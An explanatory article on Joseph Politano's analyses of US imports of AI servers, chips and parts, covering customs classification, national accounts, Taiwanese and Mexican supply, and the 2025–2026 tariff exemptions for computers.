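# Joseph Politano on US imports of computers and chips for AI

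## Politano's analyses and the statistics they use

Joseph Politano is an economic analyst and data journalist who writes Apricitas Economics, a newsletter of charts and commentary on official statistics. He used to work at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that compiles American data on jobs and prices. According to Money's *Joey Politano* (2022), he started the newsletter while working there and later made it his full-time job. NMHC's *Joseph Politano*, a short professional biography, lists international trade and industrial policy among his subjects. In October 2024 he began to follow the computers, chips and parts that American companies import to run artificial intelligence.

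In Politano's account, as of early 2026, technology companies are building AI data centers in the United States, but most of the machines inside come from factories abroad, especially in Taiwan and Mexico. When President Trump raised tariffs (taxes on imports) on a wide range of goods in 2025, his administration exempted computers and their parts, so the companies could keep buying them without the new taxes. Because so much of the equipment is imported, a large share of the boom's immediate income goes to foreign producers. The boom therefore adds much less to American gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country itself produces, than the companies spend.

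Servers and graphics processors (GPUs) come up throughout. A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network, such as storing files or running software. Data center operators stack thousands of servers in racks. A GPU is a chip that engineers first designed to draw images, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many points at once. GPUs turned out to suit training AI models because it requires doing much the same arithmetic on many numbers at once.

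A GPU rarely reaches a data center as a loose chip. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (De Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), a note by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, gives the chip designer Nvidia's hardware as an example. Nvidia's HGX baseboard holds several AI chips and the connections between them, and the baseboard is one component of a complete DGX server.

### The October 2024 post

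Politano's analyses start with *The AI Investment Boom*, published by Apricitas in October 2024. A month earlier, Microsoft had announced that it would pay to reopen a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to power its data centers. Politano took the deal as a sign of how physical the AI business had become, and set out to measure the construction and equipment behind it.

Politano first looked at data center construction, where spending was running at a record $28.6 billion a year, up 57% in one year and 114% in two. That was roughly what Americans were spending to build restaurants, bars and shops combined. A few weeks later, Advisor Perspectives' *AI Takeoff Turns Data Centers Into America's New Building Boom* (2024) cited a similar Census Bureau figure of close to $30 billion a year for private data center construction, more than double the level of late 2022, when OpenAI released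 ChatGPT.

But construction spending covers only the buildings, not the computers or the cables, fans and other parts that keep them running. For those, Politano used trade data. Net imports (imports minus exports) of large computers, his label for the customs categories that include data center servers, reached a record in August 2024. Net imports of computer parts had reached a record in July. Over twelve months, net imports in the two categories totaled more than $65 billion, over twice the annual rate of spending on the buildings.

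That comparison is rough. Subtracting exports sensibly removes machines that enter the country and leave again, but the total leaves out what American factories made for American buyers, and Politano noted that domestic production was rising too. Not every large computer went to an AI company, either. The $65 billion is best read as a measure of how much computing hardware the country was getting from abroad, and AI is the most likely reason for the rise.

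American imports of chips, computers and related components from Taiwan had already passed $38 billion over the year, up more than 140%. Computer parts were the largest item, while logic chips, which calculate rather than store data, had grown fastest, from almost nothing to nearly $5 billion a year. The Taiwanese figure includes loose chips and is not net of exports, so dividing it by the $65 billion would not give Taiwan's share.

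The rest of the post dealt with the buyers. Companies in the information technology sector had raised their net holdings of property, plant and equipment by more than $95 billion in a year, also a record. Politano contrasted this with the previous decade, when Facebook (now Meta) paid $1.2 billion for Instagram, which had 13 employees and hardly any physical assets. Meta had just spent $15.2 billion on capital equipment and buildings in six months. Software publishers' inflation-adjusted investment in equipment had risen 96% since 2021. Employment had barely grown. The whole tech sector added 32,000 jobs over the year, and the companies closest to the AI boom added practically none.

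Politano ended by arguing that demand for advanced chips was deepening American reliance on Taiwan, a reliance that the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes domestic chip factories, was supposed to reduce. His argument did not yet include tariffs or the question of how much of the spending counts toward American GDP. He added both over the next year and a half.

### The later posts

Five further posts carry the subject forward:

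- Around the start of May 2025, *Tariffs are Already Stalling the Economy* followed a first-quarter surge of computer imports into the GDP figures, where most of it turned up as investment by AI labs and other tech companies.
- On 5 October 2025, *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom* put a size on the exemption for computers and parts, $34 billion of imports a month, and argued that the boom would be impossible without it.
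- On 10 February 2026, *America's $1T AI Gamble* set the imports beside total American spending on data centers, computers and software, by then over $1 trillion a year, and estimated how little of it remained in GDP growth after subtracting imports.
- On 21 February 2026, the day after the Supreme Court struck down most of the new tariffs, *The Supreme Court Ruled Against Trump's Tariffs. Now What?* reported that the computer exemption had carried over into the replacement tariff.
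- On 5 March 2026, Politano (2026), in *Taiwan's Modern Miracle*, told the story from the seller's side, with Taiwan's economy growing at its fastest annual pace in nearly fifty years.

Outside the newsletter, he posted a chart in April 2025 showing the tariff on phones jumping 62% over two days and dropping back the next, which TechSpot reproduced. That summer he gave an early version of the exemption argument to the podcast host James Pethokoukis, in *The US economy at midyear*. He guessed that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, or a wider group of technology companies had asked the administration for the exemption, but said he did not know whether Huang had done so personally.

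Politano's archive, as of 25 October 2026, has no newer post on computer imports, though he has kept updating the charts. Using March 2026 data, he estimated that imports of large computers were running at an annual pace of $340 billion, according to Traders Union's *U.S. imports of large computers hit record $340 billion annual pace*. Data center construction had reached nearly $51 billion a year by June, compared with the $28.6 billion he started from, according to the same site's *US economy, labor markets, and macroeconomic analysis by Joseph Politano*.

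When the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, wrote about tariff-free AI hardware in April 2026, it linked to Politano's October 2025 post as a source on the exemption.

### What customs records contain

Most of the import figures in these posts are based on customs declarations. For each shipment, the importer declares details including what the good is, its value and its country of origin.

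Every good imported into the United States has a ten-digit code. The first six digits come from the Harmonized System, a list of goods that nearly all trading countries use, and the United States adds the last four. The Minneapolis Fed explains these codes in describing research by its adviser Michael Waugh, who sorted more than 18,000 ten-digit products by their relevance to AI.

Longer codes describe narrower categories of goods. The four-digit code 8471 covers what DW calls "all computers, laptops and disc drives". Within it, 8471.50 covers processing units, and de Soyres and colleagues place a DGX server there. Parts and accessories for computers have a separate code, 8473.30.

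Even the ten-digit code for GPUs understates how many the United States imports. Imports under that code are far smaller than one would expect from the number of Nvidia chips that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) produces. De Soyres and colleagues offer one plausible explanation, which is that manufacturers often build the chips into graphics cards or servers before export, so customs records a server, for example, instead of a GPU. Politano had already given the same explanation in October 2025.

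American and Taiwanese statisticians also classify computer trade differently. In July 2025 each recorded about $13 billion of trade between the two countries across three computer categories. The Americans put most of it under processing units, or servers. The Taiwanese put more of it than the Americans did under each of the other two categories, other computer units and parts. The combined total is therefore fairly reliable, but the split between "computers" and "parts", which Politano often charts separately, is less so.

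Customs officials determine a good's country of origin by where it was produced or, if several countries were involved, where it last underwent a substantial change. The port it shipped from and the source of its most valuable component don't decide its origin. If a factory in Mexico turns Taiwanese chips and other parts into what officials accept as a new product, that product enters the United States as Mexican. This rule matters a good deal for this trade because, as Politano points out, many Taiwanese chips arrive this way.

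### The national accounts

Customs records don't show whether an imported server went to an AI lab, a bank or a warehouse. For that, Politano uses the national accounts, the quarterly statistics from which the government calculates GDP. The accounts divide spending into consumption, investment, government spending, and exports minus imports. Investment includes both fixed investment (lasting assets such as buildings, equipment and software) and changes in business inventories.

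An imported computer appears twice in these accounts, once as an import, which statisticians subtract, and once in the category where it ends up, such as investment. In March 2025, after a jump in computer imports, George Pearkes, a strategist at Bespoke Investment Group, told Marketplace (2025) to expect "offsetting increases in investment and consumption" in the following months. The Apricitas post on that quarter supported the investment part of his prediction. Computer imports had risen by more than 50%, and fixed investment in computers and related equipment by 21%. Pharmaceutical imports had also surged, but most went into drug wholesalers' inventories, a difference that the customs data alone would not have shown.

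The national accounts also have limits. They group all computers together, whatever their use, and Politano warns that they capture spending on computer parts poorly, so official investment figures are probably too low. He acknowledges that it is hard to tell how much of the investment is for AI, since the same data centers also handle video streaming and cloud storage. He therefore looks at the physical assets of technology companies as a group, which narrows down the buyers but doesn't isolate AI.

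### Annualized, nominal and real figures

Politano usually gives trade and investment figures at an annualized rate: what a month or quarter would add up to if it lasted a whole year. For a monthly amount the sum is simple. The October 2025 Apricitas post put tariff-free imports of computers and parts at $34 billion a month, and

$34 billion × 12 = $408 billion a year.

The $408 billion figure is an annualized rate, not the value of the computers companies had imported in the previous twelve months. While imports are rising, the annualized rate exceeds the total for the past year, and a single month of rushed orders can push it far above that total. The $65 billion figure from October 2024 is a twelve-month total, so comparing it with the annualized figures in later posts makes the growth look somewhat steeper than it was.

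Growth rates are annualized differently, because growth compounds. If an economy grows by a fraction *g* in one quarter, its annualized growth rate is (1 + *g*)⁴ − 1. Taiwan's GDP grew at an annualized rate of 23.6% in the last quarter of 2025, which means it rose about 5.4% over those three months. Over the whole year, it rose a little more than 12%.

The other distinction is between nominal and real values. Nominal figures measure the dollars buyers paid. Real figures remove price changes, so they track the quantity and, for computers, the quality of what people bought. If a company buys a hundred servers this year and a hundred identical ones next year at a 10% higher price, its nominal spending rises by 10% and its real spending stays the same. Customs declarations are nominal, while the national accounts include both nominal and real figures.

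Politano uses both nominal and inflation-adjusted figures, sometimes within one post. In October 2025, he gave a nominal figure of $34 billion a month, or $408 billion annualized, and also put AI-related imports at more than $370 billion annualized "after adjusting for inflation". The difference between the two annualized figures is not a reliable measure of inflation, because he describes the goods in the second more broadly, including GPUs and other electronic equipment.

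For most of computing's history, adjusting for price changes made real growth higher than nominal growth, since each year's machines did more for the money. That had reversed by February 2026, when computer prices were rising at their second-fastest pace on record, according to Apricitas, and memory chip prices had more than tripled within a year. Some of the growth in the dollar value of imports since then will therefore reflect higher prices for the same equipment.

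## What counts as an AI import, and where the machines come from

Customs authorities have no code for AI equipment, so every estimate of AI imports depends on which products researchers count. The World Trade Organization counts about 100 types of product, from raw silicon and chipmaking machinery to finished servers, and estimates that they made up about 15% of world goods trade in the first half of 2025. De Soyres and colleagues count three product codes and arrive at roughly 2%. Estimates for the United States differ less, but the highest is more than twice the lowest.

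### Three definitions

De Soyres and colleagues wanted to isolate the hardware that does the computing in an AI data center. Their three codes cover processing units such as complete servers, other computer units such as Nvidia's HGX baseboard, and parts and accessories, including graphics cards. They left out laptops and the general code for processor chips, which includes both AI chips and chips for other uses. In July 2025, US imports under the three codes came to $24.3 billion, or about $291 billion annualized.

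Even this narrow definition includes goods unrelated to AI, such as servers for ordinary business use. Many people buy Nvidia's GeForce RTX, the graphics card that de Soyres and colleagues give as an example, to play video games. The definition also excludes the network switches, transformers and cooling units that a data center needs.

Politano's definition is similar but looser. His basic count is large computers plus computer parts. In the October 2025 Apricitas post, these came to $235 billion and $67 billion annualized, or $302 billion together, which is within 4% of the figure from the three codes. When he adjusts for inflation, he includes computers, parts and peripherals, and in one passage also GPUs and "other electronic equipment". He appears to be using the national accounts category labeled "Computers, peripherals, and parts" in FRED's *Imports of goods* (2025), a table in the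 St. Louis Fed's database. That category includes office laptops and printers, and it also omits power and cooling equipment.

Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a much broader definition. He had a large language model compare each of the 18,364 ten-digit codes with information about the industries involved and rate its relevance to AI infrastructure as high, medium or low, with a written reason. The model rated 645 codes high. Computer hardware accounts for about half of the trade in AI-related products, according to a passage from Waugh quoted in Conversable Economist's *How AI Boosts International Trade* (2026). The other half is electrical equipment, networking gear, cooling systems and specialty materials. Horwich (2026), in *Much more than microchips*, gives the example of refined copper, whose import value had risen 150% since 2023.

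On this definition, AI-related products made up 23% of US goods imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023. Their value grew by 73% over those two years, while imports of other goods grew by 3%. Hardware imports at least doubled, so the other half of Waugh's category grew by roughly 50% at most, which is still far faster than imports outside the category.

The weakness of Waugh's approach is that he rates products without tracking where each shipment ends up. He includes everything that enters under a code rated highly relevant. But refined copper also goes into house wiring, and the cooling systems that data centers need are also used in apartment buildings and offices, according to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026). He will also miss some equipment under codes that the model rated medium or low. Waugh got similar results when he reworded the prompt and when he tried a cruder matching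 method without a language model. The sorting is therefore fairly stable, but these tests don't measure how much of the copper went to data centers.

The timing of the growth is better evidence that AI is behind it. Imports of highly relevant goods and low-relevance goods followed nearly identical trends until the start of 2024, then diverged. By January 2026, the monthly value of highly relevant imports was 111% above its 2023 average, while the value of low-relevance imports was 14% below its own. Waugh does not separate prices from quantities, so higher prices may explain some of the gap.

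There is some confusion about what Waugh's category is worth in dollars. Horwich gives $379 billion for 2025, but that is almost certainly the 2023 figure. The evidence is a second number, the $265 billion that Bove (2026), in *The AI boom is single-handedly carrying the U.S. import market*, describes as Waugh's estimate of AI imports in 2025. It matches the *extra* imports that came from AI goods growing by 72.6% instead of the 2.5% of other goods, if they started from $379 billion:

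$379 billion × (1.726 − 1.025) ≈ $266 billion.

The 2025 total would then be $379 billion × 1.726, or about $654 billion. Figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, imply total goods imports of about $3.44 trillion that year. Waugh's category would be 19% of those imports, so his 23% is probably a share of a narrower total.

Half of Waugh's $654 billion is $327 billion, not far from the $291 billion and $302 billion of the narrower definitions. The three estimates roughly agree on computing hardware and differ mostly in how much of the surrounding equipment they count. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, which lobbies for domestic producers, put 2025 imports of data center equipment at $653 billion in *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*. It groups the goods differently, with nearly $580 billion of computing, networking and cooling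 equipment and over $70 billion of power equipment, so the near match with Waugh's total may be a coincidence.

### Politano's figures over time

Between October 2025 and the March 2026 data, Politano's estimate for large computers rose from $235 billion to $340 billion a year, and his estimate for parts rose from $67 billion to $150 billion. The later numbers come through Traders Union rather than from his newsletter, so it is worth checking them against the earlier ones. In October he put large computers 227% above their level before ChatGPT, meaning 3.27 times that level. Traders Union gives a 380% increase, or 4.8 times, which presumably refers to large computers as well. Working backward,

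$235 billion ÷ 3.27 ≈ $72 billion, and $340 billion ÷ 4.8 ≈ $71 billion.

The starting points agree, which suggests Politano was still using the same categories. The figure for parts is harder to check. It more than doubled in well under a year, and the jump in memory prices may explain part of the increase.

The October 2025 post also contains three different annualized totals, which measure different things.

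| Total | Goods | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| $302 billion | Large computers and computer parts | Apparently current dollars |
| Over $370 billion | GPUs, computers, parts and other electronic equipment | Adjusted for inflation |
| $408 billion | Computers and parts under the tariff exemption | Current dollars |

Of the three figures, the $302 billion is the closest to data center hardware. The $370 billion probably comes from the national accounts, in which case it is in 2017 prices, like the chart of the same category in Econbrowser's *The AI Boom*. The $408 billion is based on the administration's exemption list, which also covers consumer electronics, so it includes some goods that will never enter a data center.

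Switching between monthly customs data and the quarterly national accounts makes a smaller difference. A mid-2026 chart in Econbrowser's *Signal or Noise* joins the two series for computers, accessories and semiconductors by multiplying the monthly figures by 0.93. That is a gap of about 7%, compared with the 35% gap between $302 billion and $408 billion.

By February 2026, Politano put the inflation-adjusted total at nearly $400 billion. He wrote in Apricitas that exempt imports of computers and parts had reached almost $42 billion in November 2025, more than 16% of all US goods imports that month and about as much as the country bought from the entire eurozone.

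Official figures show the growth continuing through 2026. In July, according to BEA, monthly imports of computers rose by $6.9 billion and computer accessories by $6.6 billion. Total goods imports rose by only $12.0 billion on the same basis, so imports of everything else fell slightly. IndustryWeek's *US Trade Deficit Contracts Slightly in September* (2026) reported that computers and accessories again drove the increase in September.

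Goods imports then jumped to $365.3 billion in October, the highest in a series that goes back to 1992. *Trump, the trade deficit and AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) attributed the record to the president's push for American leadership in AI. Capital goods, meaning equipment that businesses use, accounted for $13.4 billion of the $21.1 billion monthly increase (EconoTimes, *U.S. Goods Imports Hit Record $365.3 Billion in October*, 2026). Capital goods imports were up 80% on a year earlier, according to a Chinese news report (杨, *美国10月贸易逆差创一年半新高*, 2026). Capital goods also include aircraft and industrial machinery, so the October numbers are a rougher guide to computer imports than the July ones.

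### Taiwan, China and the rest of Asia

Most of the computing hardware comes from Taiwan. Politano put imports from the island at about $25 billion a year in late 2023 and $160 billion a year by October 2025. He describes these only as imports from Taiwan, but they must be computers and related goods, because monthly data from de Soyres and colleagues show almost the same rise for their three codes alone. Imports from Taiwan under those codes rose from about $29 billion a year in the last quarter of 2023 to $155 billion a year in July 2025, when they made up 53% of all US imports under the three codes.

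Complete machines account for nearly all of the increase in 2025. American customs recorded $1 billion of processing units from Taiwan in January and $8.9 billion in July, while parts stayed at around $3 billion a month. The exact split between machines and parts is uncertain because American and Taiwanese records don't match. Most of the GPUs arrive already installed in the machines.

Taiwan's rise is visible even in total trade. In November 2025 the United States imported $20.3 billion of goods of all kinds directly from Taiwan and $21 billion from China. In December Taiwan was ahead, for the first time since 1992, Politano noted. Much of the change came from tariffs, which had cut China's direct sales to the United States. China was also the only major supplier whose computer sales to the United States fell in 2025, because Chinese electronics still faced a 20% tariff. In Waugh's broader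 category, China's share is now below 10%, less than that of Vietnam or Thailand.

Those figures exaggerate how far the industry has moved away from Chinese suppliers, since goods from other countries still contain Chinese components. Kelly's Dallas Fed article, *Taiwan firms key to nearshoring and reshoring to support AI boom*, describes how Taiwanese electronics companies that once built their factories in China moved production elsewhere. China received roughly 85% of Taiwan's foreign direct investment in 2010 and less than 10% in 2024–25. Much of the shift in the trade data from China to Taiwan, Vietnam or Mexico comes from the same companies making similar products in a new place.

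Politano named Vietnam among the main sources in October 2025, although its sales had grown more slowly than Taiwan's or Mexico's. In February 2026 he instead listed Malaysia, as a supplier of chips and computer parts. He wrote that Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia together provided the "vast majority" of AI-related computers and parts. Total US imports from several of these countries set records in July 2026, according to BEA (2026): $60.5 billion from Mexico, $26.4 billion from Vietnam, $25.7 billion from Taiwan and $14.0 billion from Thailand. Those totals include clothes, cars and everything else, so they don't show how the countries rank as suppliers of AI hardware.

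### Why Waugh puts Mexico first

Waugh's paper grew out of a question from Neel Kashkari, the Minneapolis Fed's president, who kept asking why trade with Mexico had not fallen despite the tariffs. Waugh attributed this largely to AI equipment. Axios reports that he found Mexico to be the largest single source of AI-related imports, with about 25%, but Politano puts Taiwan well ahead.

The two rankings are compatible because Waugh counts goods that Politano leaves out, and Mexico is a major supplier of those goods. Mexico supplied 34.6% of AI-related cooling and ventilation imports in 2024–25, the largest share of any country, according to *AI infrastructure is a North American economic security issue* (2026), an infographic by México, ¿Cómo Vamos? that uses Waugh's data. Kelly reports that Mexico exported $19.6 billion of fiber-optic cable and wire in 2025, and $15.6 billion of routers, switches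 and modems over roughly the same period.

Taiwan sells mostly computing hardware. If it supplies a quarter of Waugh's total, and hardware is half of that total, Taiwan could supply up to half of the hardware, close to its 53% share under the three codes. Mexico's lead is slight at best, and Horwich describes the two countries as equally important.

### A server assembled in Mexico

Mexico's place in the ranking also depends on how customs officials treat servers that contain Taiwanese chips. TSMC makes a GPU in Taiwan, and a manufacturer ships it with other Asian parts to a factory in Ciudad Juárez, across the border from El Paso, Texas. Workers there, often employed by Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Wiwynn or Pegatron, assemble the parts into racks of servers. Trucks then carry the racks to American data centers. If the server qualifies as Mexican, its whole value counts as an import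 from Mexico, and the American figures record neither the GPU nor its Taiwanese origin.

Very little of the server's value comes from Mexico. *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers*, an essay on a trade law blog, cites an estimate that Mexican labor, overheads and logistics could realistically account for 3–7% of the total, compared with 39% for a Mexican-made car. On that estimate, a $3 million rack counts in full as a US import from Mexico, but only $90,000 to $210,000 of it is Mexican content. Chips may account for as much as 95% of the value. Some of that value goes to the United States, where companies such as Nvidia design many of the chips, so it would also be wrong to count the whole server as Taiwanese.

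Mexico supplied about 40% of US server imports in the first months of 2026, according to a news report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Mexico (Taiwan) fact of the day* (2026). Those imports were worth $46.9 billion, compared with $53.5 billion from Taiwan. In May, Mexico sold more than Taiwan did.

The same report helps explain an odd claim in Politano's February 2026 post, that "desktops" had overtaken cars and pickup trucks as the largest American import from Mexico. According to the news report, the export that overtook autos was servers, and Kelly finds that servers, motherboards and data center components make up the vast majority of Mexico's computer exports, which exceeded $85 billion in 2025. Politano probably took the word "desktops" from a description of computers without a built-in screen, which also fits servers.

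Politano uses Mexico's imports from Taiwan to show how much of this trade begins on the island. These imports peaked at an annual pace of $80 billion in October 2025, up 315% in a year, and have remained high. Taiwan's share of Mexico's imports rose from 2.1% in 2019 to 13.4% in the year to June 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Almost 94% of Mexico's server exports over that year went to the United States.

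Politano estimated direct US imports from Taiwan at $160 billion a year. If all $80 billion of the Taiwanese products that entered Mexico had gone into machines for American buyers, the flow of Taiwanese hardware to the United States would have been about 50% larger. The true addition is smaller, because Mexico also uses Taiwanese components in televisions and other goods, and some of the products stay in Mexico.

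Foxconn, Inventec, Wistron and Pegatron announced plans in 2025 to build AI servers in Texas, and their Mexican factories can supply some of the components. Kelly cautions that companies do not always build what they announce. But if the Texas plants open, more of the hardware will enter the country as parts, and Politano's figure for large computers could level off even while American companies are installing more of them.

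## The tariff exemption for computers

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on goods from almost every country. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that gives presidents power over foreign commerce during a national emergency. A 10% baseline tariff took effect three days later, with higher rates for many countries to follow. On 11 April the White House exempted computers, computer parts, chips, smartphones and some other electronics. It listed them by customs code, so importers did not have to show that their servers were going to a data center.

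Separate tariffs also applied to goods from China and Mexico. Trump had already put a 20% tariff on all Chinese goods, with no exception for electronics, so it still applied to Chinese computers. Mexican goods that qualified under the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, had been exempt from the tariff on Mexico since March 2025. So a qualifying server from Ciudad Juárez would have entered tariff-free even if the White House had never exempted computers.

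Politano estimated in October 2025 that about half of American imports escaped the new tariffs. Computers and parts were the largest single exemption, at $34 billion a month. Waugh's broader category of AI-related goods had an effective tariff rate (duties collected divided by import value) of 4.5%, compared with 12.1% for other goods. The AI rate is above zero partly because Waugh also counts copper and electrical equipment, which the computer exemption does not cover.

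### The administration's reasons

The administration called the exemption temporary. It planned a separate tariff on chips and electronics under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on national security grounds after a Commerce Department investigation. In April 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this tariff would come "in a month or two". In early August Trump said he would sign it within two weeks. Both deadlines had passed when Politano wrote his October post.

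Officials later gave a more practical reason. When the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the agency that negotiates trade deals, imposed new tariffs in July 2026, it exempted products if taxing them could disrupt the whole economy, according to a client memo from the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group (2026). Politano similarly thought the administration feared that a badly designed tariff would hurt technology stocks and halt data center construction.

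### How much duty importers avoided

Politano estimated that without the exemption, importers would have paid an extra $8.9 billion in 2025 up to that point at the 10% baseline rate, or $19.2 billion at the rates in force for each country in October. Dividing the smaller sum by its tariff rate gives the value of the imports, and dividing the larger sum by that value gives the average rate:

$8.9 billion ÷ 0.10 = $89 billion, and $19.2 billion ÷ $89 billion ≈ 21.6%.

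Trade data at the time ran to July, about four months after the baseline tariff began, so $89 billion is roughly $22 billion a month. That is well below the $34 billion a month that entered under the exemption, and much closer to Politano's count of large computers and parts, which had reached $25 billion a month. He probably applied the tariffs only to those, in which case the duty avoided on all exempt goods was larger.

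The average rate suggests an error in the other direction. Taiwan, the main supplier, faced 20% at the time, and Mexican goods outside the USMCA faced 25%. If every supplier except Mexico had faced 20%, an average of 21.6% would mean that Politano applied the 25% rate to about a third of the imports. But if those Mexican machines qualified under the USMCA, they would have owed nothing. Removing them leaves about $60 billion of imports and, at 20%, about $12 billion of duty instead of $19.2 billion. Politano does not explain his method, so this reconstruction may be wrong, but it shows that the estimate depends heavily on the rate assumed for Mexican imports.

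The calculation also assumes that companies would have bought the same machines from the same countries after the tax. Some would have bought fewer or waited, so the government would have collected less. Politano acknowledged this simplification, saying the 10% version was applied "naively".

### Politano's argument against a selective exemption

Politano's wider complaint was that data centers could import tariff-free while nearly everyone else who builds things could not. He started from the AI boom's dependence on foreign machines, since the United States does only a small part of the manufacturing. That dependence is hard to dispute in the short run. Supporters of tariffs would answer that they want to change it, and domestic capacity is growing. American chip production rose more than 15% in the year to February 2026, according to Apricitas. But a new chip plant takes years to build,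 and the finished chips still have to be put into servers, mostly abroad.

He then claimed that the boom "would simply be impossible" if technology companies paid the tariffs that carmakers and homebuilders pay. His own February 2026 post is evidence against this. Real investment in computers and related equipment grew by nearly 50% in a year, even though memory prices more than tripled.

This is an imperfect test because memory is only one component of a server, and its price rose largely because AI companies were buying so much. A tariff would have raised prices further without any new demand. But if the boom could continue despite such price rises, a tariff of around 20% would more likely have shrunk it than prevented it.

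Even the industry's own estimate implies that a tariff would shrink the data center boom rather than end it. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, estimates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would act as a 15.6% tax on data center construction, since much of the cost of a data center is not chips or servers. CCIA estimates that this would put about $900 billion of planned American investment at risk between 2027 and 2031, or $180 billion a year. Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft alone expected to spend over $600 billion in 2026, though not all of it in the United States. CCIA has a strong incentive to choose a high figure, and its estimate is sensitive to how much spending it assumes; in June, it had put the cost at $90 billion a year.

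Politano's more original claim was that the exemption also affects investment in other industries. A company that builds an aircraft factory pays tariffs on its equipment, while a company that builds a data center pays none on its computers. This makes data centers cheaper relative to factories, so some money should move toward them. He pointed out that real investment in structures had fallen since the start of 2025 and investment in industrial equipment had grown only slowly, while investment in electronics boomed.

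Standard economics predicts an effect in this direction, but it is probably much too small to explain the gap. If importers bear the whole duty, Waugh's two rates make other imports about 7% more expensive relative to AI-related goods. The difference is larger for some equipment, such as machines with a lot of steel in them. Companies would have to be extraordinarily sensitive to relative prices for a 7% difference to explain much of a 50% rise in computer investment. The boom also began before the tariffs, and Politano was already reporting record computer imports in 2024. Tariff-free computers are clearly not enough to produce a boom, because computer investment in Canada and Britain was still below its 2022 peak in early 2026, although neither country had put comparable tariffs on computers.

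Investment elsewhere was weak for other reasons too. In his February 2026 post on the Supreme Court, Politano wrote that factory construction fell partly because companies had finished projects partly funded by the CHIPS Act and the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law with large subsidies for clean energy. Those projects would have ended with or without tariffs. Constant changes in trade policy also gave companies a reason to delay building anything that depended on taxed imports. Politano is likely right that the tariffs held back other investment, but his charts can't separate the effect of exempting computers from everything else that changed in 2025.

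Politano's argument about electricity is stronger, because taxing power equipment while exempting computers does make a shortage of power worse. Data centers also need transformers, batteries and switches, and the administration taxed all three. It put a 50% tariff on copper wiring. Spending on the construction of power plants and electrical infrastructure was stuck near $150 billion a year, while commercial electricity use in Virginia, home to the largest cluster of data centers, had risen by about 45% since 2019. The size of the tariffs' effect is unclear because the administration was also trying to cancel clean energy projects by withdrawing permits and funding. The tariffs had not stopped investment in electricity generation, which Politano reported was near a record $110 billion a year in real terms by February 2026.

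He concluded from this that the exemption should be general: "if data centers get to be exempt from tariffs, shouldn't we all?" But a uniform tariff that included computers would also remove the distortion, so to prefer zero for everyone, he also needs to show that tariffs do more harm than good. He made that case separately in February 2026, arguing that manufacturing was still losing jobs, factory construction was falling and American consumers were paying most of the cost.

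A defender of selective tariffs could also say that furniture and steel have American producers who can replace imports, while servers mostly don't. Politano replied that the administration had its priorities backward even by its own standards, because it put a 50% tariff on kitchen cabinets and none on data center computers, although domestic electronics matter far more to national security. This is a good argument that the administration was choosing tariffs by how much immediate pain they would cause, but it could equally support taxing the computers.

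That may be why people with different aims can use his figures. The Cato Institute, which cited his post on the exemption, favors free trade in general. CCIA accepts much of the same reasoning about costs but asks only for a wider exemption for data centers.

### The chip tariff of January 2026

In October 2025 Politano considered two forms that a chip tariff might take. He thought the more likely one was very high rates with an exemption for any company that "invests in the US", as Trump had recently announced for pharmaceuticals. Since most large electronics manufacturers could already cite American investments, he expected this to exempt "everything important" and leave only a few Chinese companies paying the tariff. The alternative was to tax each device on the value of the chips inside it. That would give manufacturers a real incentive to use American chips, but customs officers would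 have to check the price of every chip in a car or a medical scanner.

Trump chose neither option and instead imposed a 25% tariff under Section 232 on 14 January 2026, on a narrow range of advanced chips and products containing them. Stan (2026) explains in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that it applies to three customs subheadings for computers and parts, and only where the logic chips fall within set ranges of performance and memory bandwidth. Those ranges cover AI chips but not laptops. The proclamation exempts seven uses, including research, startups, consumer electronics and American data centers. Whether an importer pays depends on what the chip is for, whereas in Politano's version it would have depended on whether the manufacturer had invested in the United States.

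He was right about the result, though. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the US imported $143.2 billion of processing units in the first half of 2026, and importers paid no meaningful amount of the new duty on them. Even the Chinese companies he expected to suffer got a partial reprieve. In December 2025, USTR delayed a further tariff increase on Chinese chips until June 2027, but kept the existing 50% tariff in place (EY, 2025).

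### After the Supreme Court ruling

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA did not authorize tariffs. The ruling voided all the country-level tariffs, which by Politano's estimate had brought in about 73% of the new tariff revenue since Trump returned to office. The chip tariff survived because it had a different legal basis. Trump immediately replaced the voided tariffs with a flat 10% tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets a president tax imports for 150 days without approval from Congress. He kept the exemptions for computers and for most goods that qualified under the USMCA.

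Politano predicted that the administration would use those 150 days to rebuild most of the old system under other laws. One was Section 301 of the same act, which covers unfair foreign trade practices and requires an investigation first. USTR did use Section 301 on 24 July, imposing tariffs of 10% or 12.5% on 60 countries over their handling of goods made with forced labor at the minute the Section 122 tariffs expired, according to Holland & Knight's *And the (Tariff) Beat Goes On* (2026). Another law firm's summary, Steptoe's *From IEEPA to Section 301*, notes that the administration largely kept the earlier exemptions.

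On 25 November 2026 USTR proposed a second round of tariffs, on 14 economies that it accuses of building too much manufacturing capacity. Taiwan would face 15%, with an alternative of up to 25%. But 羅 (2026), in *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免*, found that the draft would exempt servers, computer parts, networking equipment and chips from Taiwan, whatever their use. Power supplies, batteries and fans shipped separately would be exempt only if they are for civil aircraft. A complete server rack from Taiwan would therefore enter free of the new tariff, while an American factory that imported a Taiwanese power supply to build its own rack would pay it. The draft repeats the pattern Politano criticized in 2025 and would penalize some of the assembly work that the administration wants to bring back to the US.

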